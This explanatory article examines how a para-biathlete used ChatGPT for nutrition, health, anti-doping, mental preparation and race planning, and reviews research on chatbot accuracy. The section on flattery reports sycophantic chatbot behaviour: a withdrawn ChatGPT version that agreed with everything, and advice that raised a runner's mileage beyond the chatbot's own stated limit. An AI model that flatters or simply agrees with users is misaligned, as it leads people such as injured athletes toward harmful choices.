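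*The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI)* (Solomon and Laye, 2025) lists the protein and carbohydrate targets on which the main expert bodies agree. An endurance athlete needs 1.2 to 2.0 g of protein and 3 to 10 g of carbohydrate per kilogram of body weight each day. The 70 kg skier therefore needs 84 to 140 g of protein and 210 to 700 g of carbohydrate. The list falls well short of both minimums and contains about a quarter of the energy needed.

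Nobody could train like that for weeks on 900 kcal a day. Murashkovskyi asked ChatGPT to calculate his "daily nutrition", compare it with his daily target and suggest adjustments for the next day, but the oats, eggs, fruit and single coffee he listed look like a big breakfast, perhaps with a salad from later in the day. The photographs of labels may have covered other foods, though the request reads as if they belonged to the foods on the list.

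A dietitian would ask whether that was everything he had eaten. A chatbot that takes the request literally will treat a partial log as a whole day, find him 2,600 kcal short and perhaps recommend far more food the next day. The mistake is harder to notice in a weekly summary. If the skier eats 3,540 kcal every day but logs only breakfast on one of them, his average comes out like this:

(6 × 3,540 + 916) ÷ 7 = 3,165 kcal

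He would appear to be 375 kcal short every day, which is believable enough that he might act on it. Writing "breakfast only" or "complete day" at the top of each list prevents this mistake.

Labels can also cause errors. They usually give values per 100 g, so a model that doesn't scale down the figure for the walnuts counts 654 kcal instead of 131. A model can also undercount the oats by treating them as cooked, since 80 g of cooked porridge has less than a fifth of the energy of 80 g of dry oats. Murashkovskyi wrote "dry", a detail that people tend to leave out.

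### How accurately chatbots count

The most relevant test used the model that Murashkovskyi had at the start of his six months. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, asked the paid version of ChatGPT to estimate the nutritional content of 195 dishes. Most came from a recipe site and a research collection of meal photographs, and nutritionists cooked and weighed the other 25. The researchers gave ChatGPT more information in each round, and its average calorie error fell.

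| What ChatGPT received | Error, all 195 dishes | Error, 25 weighed dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| Photo and hidden details, such as the type of fat | 24.4% | 13.6% |
| Photo, ingredients and amounts | 13.9% | 6.9% |

Murashkovskyi's routine was closest to the bottom right-hand corner. An error of 6.9% on his list would be 63 kcal, about the same as the uncertainty in his own ranges. Estimates of protein, one of the things he most wanted to know about, were less accurate, with an average error of 13.1% on the weighed dishes even when ChatGPT had the amounts. In a fourth round, the researchers left out the photo and kept the ingredients, and the estimates got worse, even though the amounts should be enough to calculate the answer. This suggests that ChatGPT was partly estimating when it could have been calculating. The researchers had also told it to show its intermediate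 steps and not to make assumptions, which Murashkovskyi's request didn't do.

An athlete who sends only photographs of meals does much worse. *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the older ChatGPT-4o was off by an average of 35.8% on energy and 60.7% on protein across 52 photographs. The model underestimated big portions most, and skiers eat a lot of them. In one case it estimated a 480 g plate of lentil curry at 255 g.

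Food diaries kept without AI are not very accurate either. Fridolfsson and colleagues pooled four studies of athletes who estimated their own portions, and the diaries were off by 26.5% on average. Murashkovskyi had no dietitian, so his realistic alternatives were a diary like that, a calorie-counting app or no record at all. A kitchen scale and a chatbot compare well with those.

Newer models still have difficulty with portions. In *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on more than 2,000 photographs of meals. On the American meals, the mid-sized model, Sonnet 4.6, was off by an average of 117 kcal. ChatGPT-5 had been off by 133 kcal on a smaller sample from the same collection. The researchers concluded that the models' main weakness was estimating how much food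 was on the plate. Murashkovskyi avoided this problem by weighing his food.

They also tested the models on packaged products. When the nutrition panel wasn't visible, Sonnet declined to give figures for 298 of 300 products. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, gave a number every time, and for nearly 18% of products that number was 280 kcal. An athlete can guard against such guesses by asking the chatbot to copy out the label before calculating, then checking a line or two against the packet. That check takes more effort for someone with Murashkovskyi's eyesight, and small print may be one reason sending photographs suited him.

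### The risk of eating too little

A chatbot can add up an athlete's food correctly and still lead them to eat too little if the target is too low. Murashkovskyi mentions "my daily target" in his request but doesn't say what it is, and it is unclear who set it.

Sports dietitians look at energy availability, the energy left for the rest of the body after training. They subtract the energy used in exercise from the energy eaten and divide by fat-free mass, which is body weight without the fat. If the imaginary skier has 12% body fat, his fat-free mass is about 62 kg. On a full diet he has:

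(3,540 − 990) ÷ 62 = 41 kcal per kg

Suppose a chatbot gives him 2,500 kcal as a target, a common guideline for an average man:

(2,500 − 990) ÷ 62 = 24 kcal per kg

Researchers often treat anything below 30 as low. That limit comes mainly from studies of women, and men may tolerate somewhat lower values, but a skier who stays below 30 for weeks risks relative energy deficiency in sport. In this condition, the body uses less energy for hormones, bone and the immune system, so the athlete recovers badly, falls ill more often and may lose bone strength. This can happen even if he meets the target in his log every day.

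ChatGPT's tendency to underestimate large meals would probably lead an athlete to eat more, because his log would show less food than he ate. Overcounting food or setting the target too low is more dangerous for a skier in heavy training. Falling weight, poor sleep and sessions that feel harder than they should are reasons to distrust the log.

Chatbots may not mention this risk unless asked. Solomon and Laye put questions about nutrition for training and racing to six chatbots in October 2024 and compared the answers with 20 points that a good answer should contain. Four of the six, including the smaller ChatGPT model, did poorly on energy availability. Overall scores ranged from 31% to 74%, and the full ChatGPT-4o scored between 64% and 73%. Answers lost marks for omissions as well as errors, so these scores don't mean that a third of what ChatGPT-4o wrote was false.

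The same researchers gave the chatbots 111 multiple-choice questions like those in an American exam for sports dietitians, and the scores rose to between 61% and 89%. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored only 39% on a one-line open question. Its open answer had evidently left out much of the information it could supply. An athlete who asks "Am I eating enough to cover my training?" may therefore get a much better answer than one who asks for a calorie total.

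ChatGPT-4o's answers were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the questions four days later. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* reports inconsistency between sessions in what seems to be the same assessment, but Solomon and Laye's own scores don't support that. The review also found that chatbots were generally better on drinking during endurance events and protein timing than on supplements or disordered eating.

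The US Anti-Doping Agency, which also educates athletes about food, warns in *Using ChatGPT for Sports Nutrition Advice* that athletes who rely on AI blindly could eat too few calories and too little carbohydrate. Part of its reasoning, that ChatGPT can't take an athlete's circumstances into account, is out of date, since Murashkovskyi could send it his training and meals every day. But the warning still applies when he leaves something out, as he seems to have done with the rest of that day's food.

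### "Sometimes, as a doctor"

The published prompts include no medical exchange, so it is unknown what Murashkovskyi asked ChatGPT when he used it as a doctor. He may have asked whether to train with a sore throat, what a blood test meant or which painkiller to take, and these questions carry very different risks. It is also unknown whether he checked the answers with a physician.

In the most widely reported recent test of chatbots on health questions, about half the answers were problematic. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 and published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly so, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat”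 or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Nutrition and athletic performance were among the chatbots' weakest topics, while vaccines and cancer were among their strongest.

Those figures are a poor guide to the quality of the advice Murashkovskyi got. The researchers wrote questions that would steer the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it produces a higher failure rate than ordinary questions would. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which was already old at the time of the test and far weaker than GPT-5. The ranking of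 topics is probably more durable than the percentages, because the internet is full of confident bad advice on diets and athletic performance, and chatbots learn from it.

Language models have a different weakness in diagnosis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes researchers who found that they "collapse prematurely into single answers", while doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down. A skier who feels unusually tired three weeks before the Games may have trained too hard, eaten too little, slept badly because of air-raid alarms or caught a virus. If he has been discussing training with ChatGPT every day, he will probably frame his question in terms of training. A chatbot that settles on the first plausible explanation will then tell him to train less, which does little to help if he needs more food or a blood test.

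Scripted questions also don't test how the user affects the result. In a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 adults in Britain to read descriptions of invented patients and decide what might be wrong and what kind of care each patient needed. Some used one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35% of cases, and they were no better than the comparison group at choosing the right level of care.

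The participants often gave the chatbot incomplete information, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. Better models can help by asking more questions. Murashkovskyi had some advantages over these participants because he was describing his own body, had scientific training and was used to writing detailed requests. But his food list shows that an experienced user can still omit the most important information.

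OpenAI has encouraged people to ask ChatGPT about their health. In 2025 it published HealthBench, a test that uses 5,000 health conversations and marking criteria from 262 physicians, and it presented GPT-5 as its best model yet for health questions. In January 2026, two months before the Games, it introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate area where users could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said this was meant to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment. Its usage policies from October 2025 also prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. OpenAI therefore offered ChatGPT as a way for Murashkovskyi to prepare for an appointment or have a test result explained, but not as a replacement for a doctor.

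### Medicines, supplements and doping

An athlete who takes bad advice about a medicine can lose a medal even if the medicine does him no harm. Under the anti-doping rule of strict liability, athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it. *Why checking Global DRO matters* (2026), published by Australia's anti-doping agency, Sport Integrity Australia, says this applies no matter who prescribed the substance. It would also apply if a chatbot had recommended it.

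USADA's *Have you ever accepted a substance without knowing its prohibited status?* describes Jackson, a 22-year-old at the 2021 US Paralympic track and field trials. He was in a hurry and already feeling the heat when his coach offered him a pill for energy, and he took it without asking what it was. USADA uses his story to teach athletes to check for themselves, however much they trust the person advising them. The lesson also applies to Murashkovskyi, who trusted ChatGPT as a coach.

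Whether a medicine is allowed can depend on the date, the dose, how the athlete takes it and whether he is competing. A new Prohibited List from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) takes effect every 1 January. The tennis player Maria Sharapova had legally taken the heart drug meldonium for years when WADA banned it from 1 January 2016. She tested positive that month and served a 15-month ban. Murashkovskyi's six months with ChatGPT also included a 1 January, in 2026. GPT-5's training data ended in 2024, so ChatGPT could use the 2026 list only by searching the web. It can do this, but a user who gets a quick answer may not notice whether it did.

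Timing also matters within a single week. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in some cold remedies, is permitted out of competition but banned above a certain concentration on race day. The competition period usually starts at 11:59 pm the evening before the race, according to the International Testing Agency's guide for athletes (ITA, 2026). A skier could safely take a tablet on Tuesday but fail a test after taking the same product on Sunday. The question "Is this allowed?" is therefore too vague to answer safely with a simple yes.

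Anti-doping organisations have published very little about asking chatbots which medicines are allowed, and tests of chatbots on the Prohibited List are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a review by Sport Integrity Australia and its medical committee of the software that Australian family doctors use for prescribing. It found that some programs aren't updated when the list changes and that such programs can't account for competition status or the rules of a particular sport. A chatbot with web search could do better, but nobody guarantees that it will. UKAD (2025), the British agency, studied a chatbot to help athletes report doping and concluded that the need for accuracy might limit what it could cover at first. There are general tests of chatbots on medicines, but the best-known early one, from 2023, is too old to be much evidence about GPT-5. In that test, the free ChatGPT correctly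 answered only about 10 of 39 real questions sent to a pharmacy service, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT fails to answer drug-related questions, new study finds* (2023).

The official way to check a medicine is to search Global DRO, an online database run by anti-doping agencies, or to ask the national anti-doping organisation or a sports doctor or pharmacist. A Ukrainian athlete can't rely on Global DRO alone because, according to USADA, it covers only brands from the United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. For a medicine bought in Kyiv, Murashkovskyi would have to search for the active ingredient instead of the brand and confirm the answer with Ukraine's anti-doping organisation. ChatGPT could reasonably help him identify the ingredient from a photograph of the packet, provided he checked the name before looking it up. If he needed a banned medicine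 for a genuine illness, he would have to apply for a therapeutic use exemption.

Global DRO doesn't cover supplements, and advice about food can lead to a doping problem when it includes them. Given a partial log showing 38 g of protein, a chatbot might well suggest a protein powder. Many athletes would see nothing unusual in that, since 50 to 70% of Olympians and Paralympians use supplements, according to *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition*. But some products contain banned substances that the manufacturer doesn't declare. NSWIS's *Caution not fearmongering best response to supplement report* discusses Australian research in which 57% of the products that tested positive didn't list the banned ingredient on the packaging or website. Neither ChatGPT nor a dietitian can find an undeclared ingredient by reading the label. Athletes who want a supplement are better off with one from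 a batch that an independent laboratory has tested, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

Even a permitted medicine can be contaminated. *Generic Pharmaceuticals as a Source of Diuretic Contamination in Athletes* describes an athlete who had declared taking ibuprofen and tested positive in 2014 for a banned diuretic, a drug that increases urine. Each ibuprofen tablet contained about 2.5 mg of the diuretic. Clear evidence of where a substance came from can reduce the penalty, so it makes sense to keep the packet, the batch number and a record of the official check. A saved ChatGPT conversation would show that an athlete had asked about the medicine, but he would still have to explain why he hadn't checked it properly.

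## Motivation and mental preparation

Murashkovskyi's published requests don't show ChatGPT motivating him or acting as his psychologist, but two of his comments to OpenAI come close. He says that asking for a weekly plan "reduces planning fatigue", and that his race-day plan was "mentally grounding" and keeps him from "improvising under stress". In both cases, the plan helped him psychologically by leaving him fewer decisions to make, which is quite different from talking to ChatGPT about fear or a loss of motivation.

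Air attacks on Kyiv were disturbing Murashkovskyi's sleep, which gave him another reason to want that kind of talk. He says training helps him cope, so a plan that kept him training in those months may have helped his state of mind as well as his fitness.

### What a sport psychologist does before a race

Anxiety harms performance mainly by diverting attention. An athlete may start thinking about the crowd or the result, or monitoring movements that normally need no thought. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport* (Schweickle, Appaneal and colleagues, 2026), a position statement for Australia's professional body for sports scientists, reviews the methods psychologists use to counter this.

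The first is goal setting. A medal depends partly on other people, so psychologists prefer goals about how the athlete skis or shoots. In experiments with long jumpers, basketball players and golfers, a cue for the whole movement, such as "drive", worked better under pressure than a cue for one part of it, such as "arch back". Aiming for something good ("hit the next target") instead of trying to avoid something bad ("don't miss") also seems to help.

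Athletes also prepare phrases to say to themselves. Encouraging phrases usually suit competition, though instructions may work better for fine movements, which would include shooting. In imagery, athletes rehearse the race in their minds, and the benefit grows with practice. However, some elite golfers lost control of their images at critical moments and played worse. The evidence on relaxation is mixed, with 13 of 21 randomised trials finding that it improved performance soon afterwards. An athlete who feels flat before a start may need energising instead.

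ChatGPT can help prepare for all of these. It can turn "I want a medal" into goals for each lap, suggest phrases and write an imagery script, which a skier with limited sight can have his phone read aloud. A psychologist who worked at a Games told The Psychologist, a British magazine, that the main job there was to "put the fire out before it really gets going". ChatGPT can help with that only if the athlete mentions the problem, because it can't watch him at the range or notice that he has gone quiet at breakfast.

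### A routine for aiming by sound

A pre-performance routine is a fixed sequence of thoughts and actions before a particular skill. It suits shooting because the athlete decides when to fire. Schweickle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which routines had moderate to large benefits, with and without pressure. Standard routines worked as well as individual ones, so a routine from a chatbot may help even if it isn't tailored to the athlete. The example below is for an imaginary vision-impaired biathlete.

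1. On the way into the range, the skier eases off and breathes out slowly.
2. On the mat, the skier puts on the headphones and checks by touch that the rifle, cheek and elbows are in their usual places.
3. The skier takes one slow breath and thinks "listen".
4. The skier fires when the tone is high and steady, then breathes once before the next target.
5. After a miss, the skier thinks "listen" again and moves on to the next target.

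The cue word "listen" covers the whole task, whereas "squeeze gently" would draw attention to the trigger finger. The skier thinks the word silently because talking would make the tone harder to hear. The imagery for this routine should consist of the rising tone and the feel of the mat.

The routine also has to be quick. Five extra seconds at each of the four stops would add 20 seconds to a race, and each miss adds 60, so the routine saves time only if it prevents more than one miss every three races. Murashkovskyi hit all 20 targets at Tesero, so a routine could not have improved his shooting there, and an extra 20 seconds would have lost him second place. A skier who already shoots that well should use a routine to replace existing habits without adding time.

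Mental preparation advice meant for sighted shooters is easy to recognise. A chatbot might recommend fixing the eyes on the target, which has helped footballers with penalties, or listening to music to keep the mind off the movement. It might also suggest squeezing a soft ball in the left hand for 30 to 45 seconds before each shooting stage. Gymnasts who did this performed better than a comparison group in a university final, but it would add at least two minutes to a biathlete's race over four stages.

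Practising a routine matters more than its exact wording. Wergin, Beckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating cumulative effects of pre-performance routine interventions in beach volleyball serving*, randomly assigned 54 players to one of three routines or a control group and found no difference in serving accuracy under pressure. The players had only the time between two sets of ten serves to learn their routines. A biathlete would do better to learn the routine in quiet sessions and then add crowd noise and a small forfeit for misses. Schweickle and colleagues recommend involving a psychologist in that second stage, because too much pressure in practice can harm an athlete's wellbeing. According to *Metacognition and action*, routines also need regular revision so that they don't become too automatic to hold the athlete's attention.

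### Do chatbots help athletes mentally?

Researchers have hardly tested whether chatbots work for athletes, so *Chatbots in applied sport psychology opportunities and challenges* (2026) urges caution. The most relevant study came out in October 2026, seven months after Murashkovskyi's race.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Psychological Counseling Types on Stress, Athlete Burnout, and Resilience*, compared three groups of South Korean athletes over 12 weeks. Twenty-three athletes talked for 15 to 20 minutes twice a week to a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up for counselling with GPT-5.2, one of the models available to Murashkovskyi. Another 27 saw a human counsellor, and 23 received no counselling. On a scale from 1 to 5, stress fell significantly only among those with a human counsellor, from 3.08 to 2.75. In the chatbot group, the feeling of achieving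 too little in one's sport fell from 2.80 to 2.24.

The results are hard to interpret because the researchers took the athletes' preferences into account instead of assigning them at random. The athletes who saw a counsellor were also more stressed at the start than the chatbot group, so they had more room to improve. The study also didn't measure sporting performance. Still, one plausible explanation for the chatbot's result is that it was instructed to end each conversation with one very small action that the athlete could take immediately. In his published requests, Murashkovskyi also asks what to do next, and an athlete who gets a manageable task every day may well feel that he is making progress.

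A stricter trial has no results yet. Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, plan to randomly assign 86 elite athletes to four weeks with either a talking AI coach or a wordless relaxation recording. They will measure anxiety in the 24 hours before a competition and ask how much the athletes expect their programme to help.

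The most detailed account of ChatGPT as a motivator comes from a researcher who tested it on himself. In *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach*, Lee (2025) describes preparing for a half-marathon with ChatGPT over two months. He could run about 2 km at the start and finished the race. He didn't need encouragement when he was keen to train, and when his motivation dropped, he often didn't open ChatGPT at all. A human coach would probably have called after a missed session. ChatGPT can send reminders if the user schedules them, but someone losing interest in training can ignore them. Murashkovskyi, who chatted with it almost every day, may have had less of this problem.

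*The associations of AI assisted training on sport performance among student athletes* reports that AI-assisted training is associated with greater confidence and better performance. The indirect link between training and performance through confidence was small, though, and more successful athletes may have had better access to the technology.

Research on chatbots is more advanced outside sport. Lee cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots produced small to moderate improvements in people's physical activity, diet and sleep, with limited evidence that the changes lasted. The best-known result in patients comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College in the United States. Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list.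 Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those using Therabot, much more than in those on the waiting list. But Therabot's developers had trained it on therapy conversations, and staff monitored its messages. Murashkovskyi used a general chatbot without such monitoring, and a healthy athlete's nerves before a race are a different problem from depression.

### Believing in the method

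Athletes often perform better when they trust a method, whether or not the method itself has any effect. In a typical experiment on this placebo effect, researchers give athletes an inert capsule, tell them it contains caffeine and measure how much they improve. Researchers usually report the result as *d*, the average improvement divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the results are.

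*Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Motor Performance* (Brietzke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collected 13 reviews of such research. The review most relevant to sport put the effect at 0.36, with a plausible range of 0.21 to 0.50. Others ranged from 0.09, in trials of caffeine and similar supplements, to 0.93, in three small studies of children. *Placebo effects of caffeine on sport performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 17 studies, gives 0.49 for fake caffeine. That is probably too high, because it compares people with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain part of the gain. *Psychological Determinants of Whole-Body Endurance Performance*, a 2015 review, cites 0.22 for endurance exercise.

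To see what this could mean in a race, suppose that similar skiers' times over 12.5 km have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. This figure is an assumption, because the results from Tesero mix skiers of very different abilities.

0.22 × 60 = 13 seconds

0.36 × 60 = 22 seconds

Murashkovskyi finished ten seconds ahead of Suiarko, so belief alone could in principle have gained him a place. I doubt it gave him that much of an advantage, because his rivals presumably believed in their own coaches and methods. The experiments mostly tested people below elite level, shortly after they took a capsule, and six months of conversation may work differently. Reuters' *Paralympics Ukraine biathlete credits ChatGPT for silver win* quotes him calling ChatGPT a "revolutionary technology", but he said this after winning a medal. We don't know how strongly he believed in it beforehand.

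Trust can also help because an athlete who believes in a plan is more likely to complete it and less likely to worry that another would be better. *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* reports small to medium links between confidence and performance. If Murashkovskyi trained more consistently because he trusted ChatGPT, he would have gained extra fitness even from an average plan.

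The placebo effect makes it hard for any athlete to judge a method, including a human psychologist's, by how well it seemed to work. In the 2015 review, nine of 20 results for mental training without a placebo group were smaller than 0.22, the size of the placebo effect itself. The effect also works in reverse. Brietzke and colleagues report an average harm of 0.37 in five studies where athletes expected a treatment to make them worse. An athlete who loses faith in his plan the night before a race could therefore ski worse on the same training.

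### Flattery, dependence and distress

A supportive chatbot can do harm by encouraging a bad idea. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This makes chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that, according to the Greek news site LiFO (2025), agreed with everything, even when it was wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. Murashkovskyi therefore started with a less sycophantic model, though GearJunkie's writer still found GPT-5 too ready to confirm the writer's choices.

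For an athlete, the obvious danger is being encouraged to train too much. Lee asked ChatGPT whether his weekly mileage was too low. It replied that 20 to 25 km was appropriate and that he should increase by 5 to 10% a week, and then suggested this for the following week if his recovery was good:

| Session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 km | 9 km |
| Wednesday | Intervals | Intervals |
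| Friday | 6 km | 6 km |
| Saturday | 5 km | 7 km |
| Sunday | 12 km | 14 km |
| Total without intervals | 29 km | 36 km |

That is a 24% increase, more than twice the limit given in the same answer, and the starting week was already above 25 km. ChatGPT may have been giving Lee the answer he seemed to want, or it may just have failed to add up the sessions. Either way, the remedy is to check the total against the rule.

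Pain calls for more caution. When Lee reported a mild pinching in his right hip, ChatGPT halved or slowed his intervals but kept a 7 km tempo run, which he was to shorten if the discomfort grew. It also suggested a clinical assessment if the discomfort persisted. That is reasonable advice for a healthy 25-year-old, but Lee mentions in his acknowledgements that he has had five operations on his right knee. He didn't include this in his opening instructions to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT didn't ask about earlier injuries in its published answer. A coach would want to know about the operations before deciding on the tempo run.

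An athlete who hopes to race with an injury can test ChatGPT for sycophancy by asking for advice in two separate chats, saying in one that he wants to race and in the other that he would rather withdraw. If ChatGPT agrees with him both times, its advice is based on his wishes and he needs a doctor's opinion. He can also leave out his preference and ask for the strongest reasons against racing.

In a 2025 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may also have sought it out more. Daily use isn't a problem in itself for an athlete who trains every day. It is more worrying if he can't do an easy session without asking, repeats a question until he gets the answer he wants, or stops discussing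 his training with his coach. Murashkovskyi applies the advice from memory, which suggests that he could manage a session without ChatGPT.

The most serious failure for a chatbot would be to miss signs that someone is in danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Less explicit distress is easier to miss. If an athlete writes that he slept badly and doesn't feel like training, a chatbot may reasonably suggest an easy day. If he writes this every day for three weeks, even at the base where the nights are quieter, or says that nothing seems worth the effort, he needs a person to talk to. Nothing Murashkovskyi has said publicly suggests that he was in that position.

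Kim and colleagues' study can't show how well a chatbot responds to athletes in distress. The researchers told their chatbot not to probe for distress, so that athletes would feel comfortable, and they didn't read the conversations, to protect the athletes' privacy. They received no reports of harm, but they relied on athletes to come forward.

Athletes still have good reasons to use a chatbot. Back and colleagues write that many athletes see admitting to anxiety as a threat to their careers, that frequent travel makes regular appointments difficult and that only a few top teams can afford specialists. Whether Murashkovskyi's team has a psychologist is not public. ChatGPT answers in Ukrainian, even at three in the morning after an air-raid alarm, and the cheaper of its two main paid plans cost $20 a month during his season. The coach who helps decide whether he races doesn't see the conversation,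 although OpenAI stores it. Telling a chatbot about ordinary nerves or a bad week is probably better than keeping quiet about them.

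## The race-day plan and what decided the race

In the last of the five requests that OpenAI published, Murashkovskyi asked for a plan for a race like the one in which he won his medal. He told ChatGPT that he had a 12.5 km individual race the next day and that the weather would be warm and sunny. The course had been heavy that day, he wrote, with parts that were wet and slushy, "like mush". He wanted a plan for the next 24 hours that covered sleep, food and equipment in the evening, and food, drink and warm-up in the morning. He also asked how to pace the race "in general terms" and how to recover afterwards, but he didn't ask about shooting.

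### Which race the plan was for

The request has no date, but the weather suggests 8 March. IBU's calendar lists three World Cup weeks that season before the Paralympics, at Canmore in Canada, Notschrei in Germany and Jakuszyce in Poland, and none of them fits. Canmore was cold and windy in December, according to the Canadian Paralympic Committee's *Canada wins three gold medals and a bronze*. The Ukrainian team missed the individual race at Notschrei, according to IBU's *Strong Winds, Big Stories*. IBU's *Sprint Races Open Final Para Biathlon World Cup in Jakuszyce* describes a light frost and a fast course there three days before the individual race on 25 January.

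The weather at Tesero was very different. On 7 March, the day before the individual race, one athlete skied in shorts and joked to the International Paralympic Committee (IPC, 2026) that these were the Summer Games. The IBU reports sunshine on both days and snow that grew slushier during the second day. Murashkovskyi could have written the request before a domestic race in Ukraine, but 8 March is by far the most likely date.

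If so, he wrote it on the day he finished seventh in the 7.5 km sprint, having missed two of his ten targets. In the request he mentioned the state of the snow but not the race he had just skied. A coach would have started with the race, because a skier who was slow on the course needs different advice from one who was fast but shot badly. He may have told ChatGPT about the race in another conversation.

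### What a good plan contains

A good answer is mostly routine advice. In the evening, the skier eats a familiar dinner with plenty of carbohydrate, drinks enough to make up for a hot day and packs everything he needs. He doesn't need to load up on carbohydrate as a marathon runner would. A 34-minute race at perhaps 20 kcal a minute uses about 680 kcal, or at most 170 g of carbohydrate, and a trained skier's muscles usually hold more than twice that. Advice to take energy gels on the course would also be meant for longer races.

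Breakfast should come about three hours before the start. Sports dietitians usually recommend 1 to 4 g of carbohydrate per kilogram of body weight in the last few hours before a race, so the hypothetical 70 kg skier from earlier sections might eat 140 g. The warm-up is mostly easy skiing with a few short, faster stretches, and it should be shorter than usual on a hot day. ChatGPT needed the start time to schedule any of this, but Murashkovskyi didn't include it in the request.

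Heat also affects shooting. Scott Meenagh, a British skier who missed five targets in the sitting race that day, said in ParalympicsGB's *Scott Meenagh takes pride despite challenging shooting conditions* (2026) that the heat made him hyperventilate a little. Biathletes hold their breath between shots, so he had to wait a moment longer. A good plan for a warm day would include cold drinks, light clothing and an extra breath on the shooting mat, even for a skier who hadn't asked about shooting.

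Effort is a better guide to pace than speed in slush, because the same speed takes more work. Starting slightly too slowly is safer than starting too fast. Cai Jiayun of China, who won the men's standing race on 8 March, told IBU that he had watched a video of his sprint the day before and decided to start slower and speed up towards the end. He was 12th after missing his first shot and took the lead after the third shooting stage.

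How quickly a skier needs to recover depends on when they race next. The next biathlon event was on 13 March, five days later, but some athletes had cross-country races in between. A skier who races again in two days should start eating carbohydrate soon after the finish, whereas one with five days can be more relaxed about it. Murashkovskyi didn't tell ChatGPT when his next race was.

A chatbot can also confuse his event with better-known forms of biathlon. Advice to clean his rifle and check the sights that evening would have been wrong because the rifles at the range are shared. A warning about penalty loops would have confused the individual race with the sprint. Sports writers make that mistake too. For example, IBU's *Rad-Trick! Taras Rad secures three wins at the Para Biathlon World Cup* mentions penalty loops in the individual races at Jakuszyce.

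### What ChatGPT couldn't know

Skis may have mattered more than anything in the plan. Water in warm snow creates suction under a ski, so technicians choose a base with a coarser pattern of grooves and a wax for wet conditions. They test several pairs on the course, often until shortly before the start. ChatGPT can explain this process but can't determine which pair is fastest that morning. If better skis made Murashkovskyi 1% faster over the whole race, they would have saved him 20 seconds, twice his margin over Dmytro Suiarko, who finished third.

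The request didn't include a map or profile of the course either. ChatGPT could advise him to relax before the range, but it couldn't tell him whether the last few hundred metres before it went uphill or where the slush was deepest. His team had better information. A year before the Games, Ukrainians took all three podium places in a men's race at a test event in Val di Fiemme, the valley where Tesero lies, according to IBU's *Final Tune-Up Before Para Biathlon World Championships*.

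The pacing plan also had to work for his guide, Trush. If Murashkovskyi wanted to start slowly, Trush had to start slowly too, so the plan would be of little use unless both had read it. The request doesn't mention a guide, although "VI" implies he might have one.

Suiarko's race shows how a guide can provide information that no plan from the night before could include. He told Komersant Ukrainian (*Parabiathlete Suyarko wins bronze at the Paralympics*, 2026) that he had nearly decided not to start, because the individual is his least favourite distance. He changed his mind after a discussion about tactics: he would need to shoot well but wouldn't have to ski as fast as in the sprint. During the race, he asked not to hear his position until he had finished shooting. His guide then told him they were fourth, two seconds behind third, and they raced the last lap for the medal.

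### How much to slow down before shooting

The main tactical decision in an individual race is how hard to ski into the range. Slowing down costs a few seconds but gives the skier time to control his breathing, and it pays if he then hits enough extra targets. With five shots at each stop and a minute for each miss, the increase in hit rate needed to break even is:

seconds lost at each stop ÷ (5 × 60)

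| Time lost at each stop | Time lost over four stops | Increase needed in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 12 seconds | 1 percentage point |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.7 points |
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 3.3 points |
| 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 points |

A skier who goes 10% slower over the last 300 m before the range loses roughly five seconds. If slowing down raises his hit rate from 90% to 92%, his average time still improves slightly.

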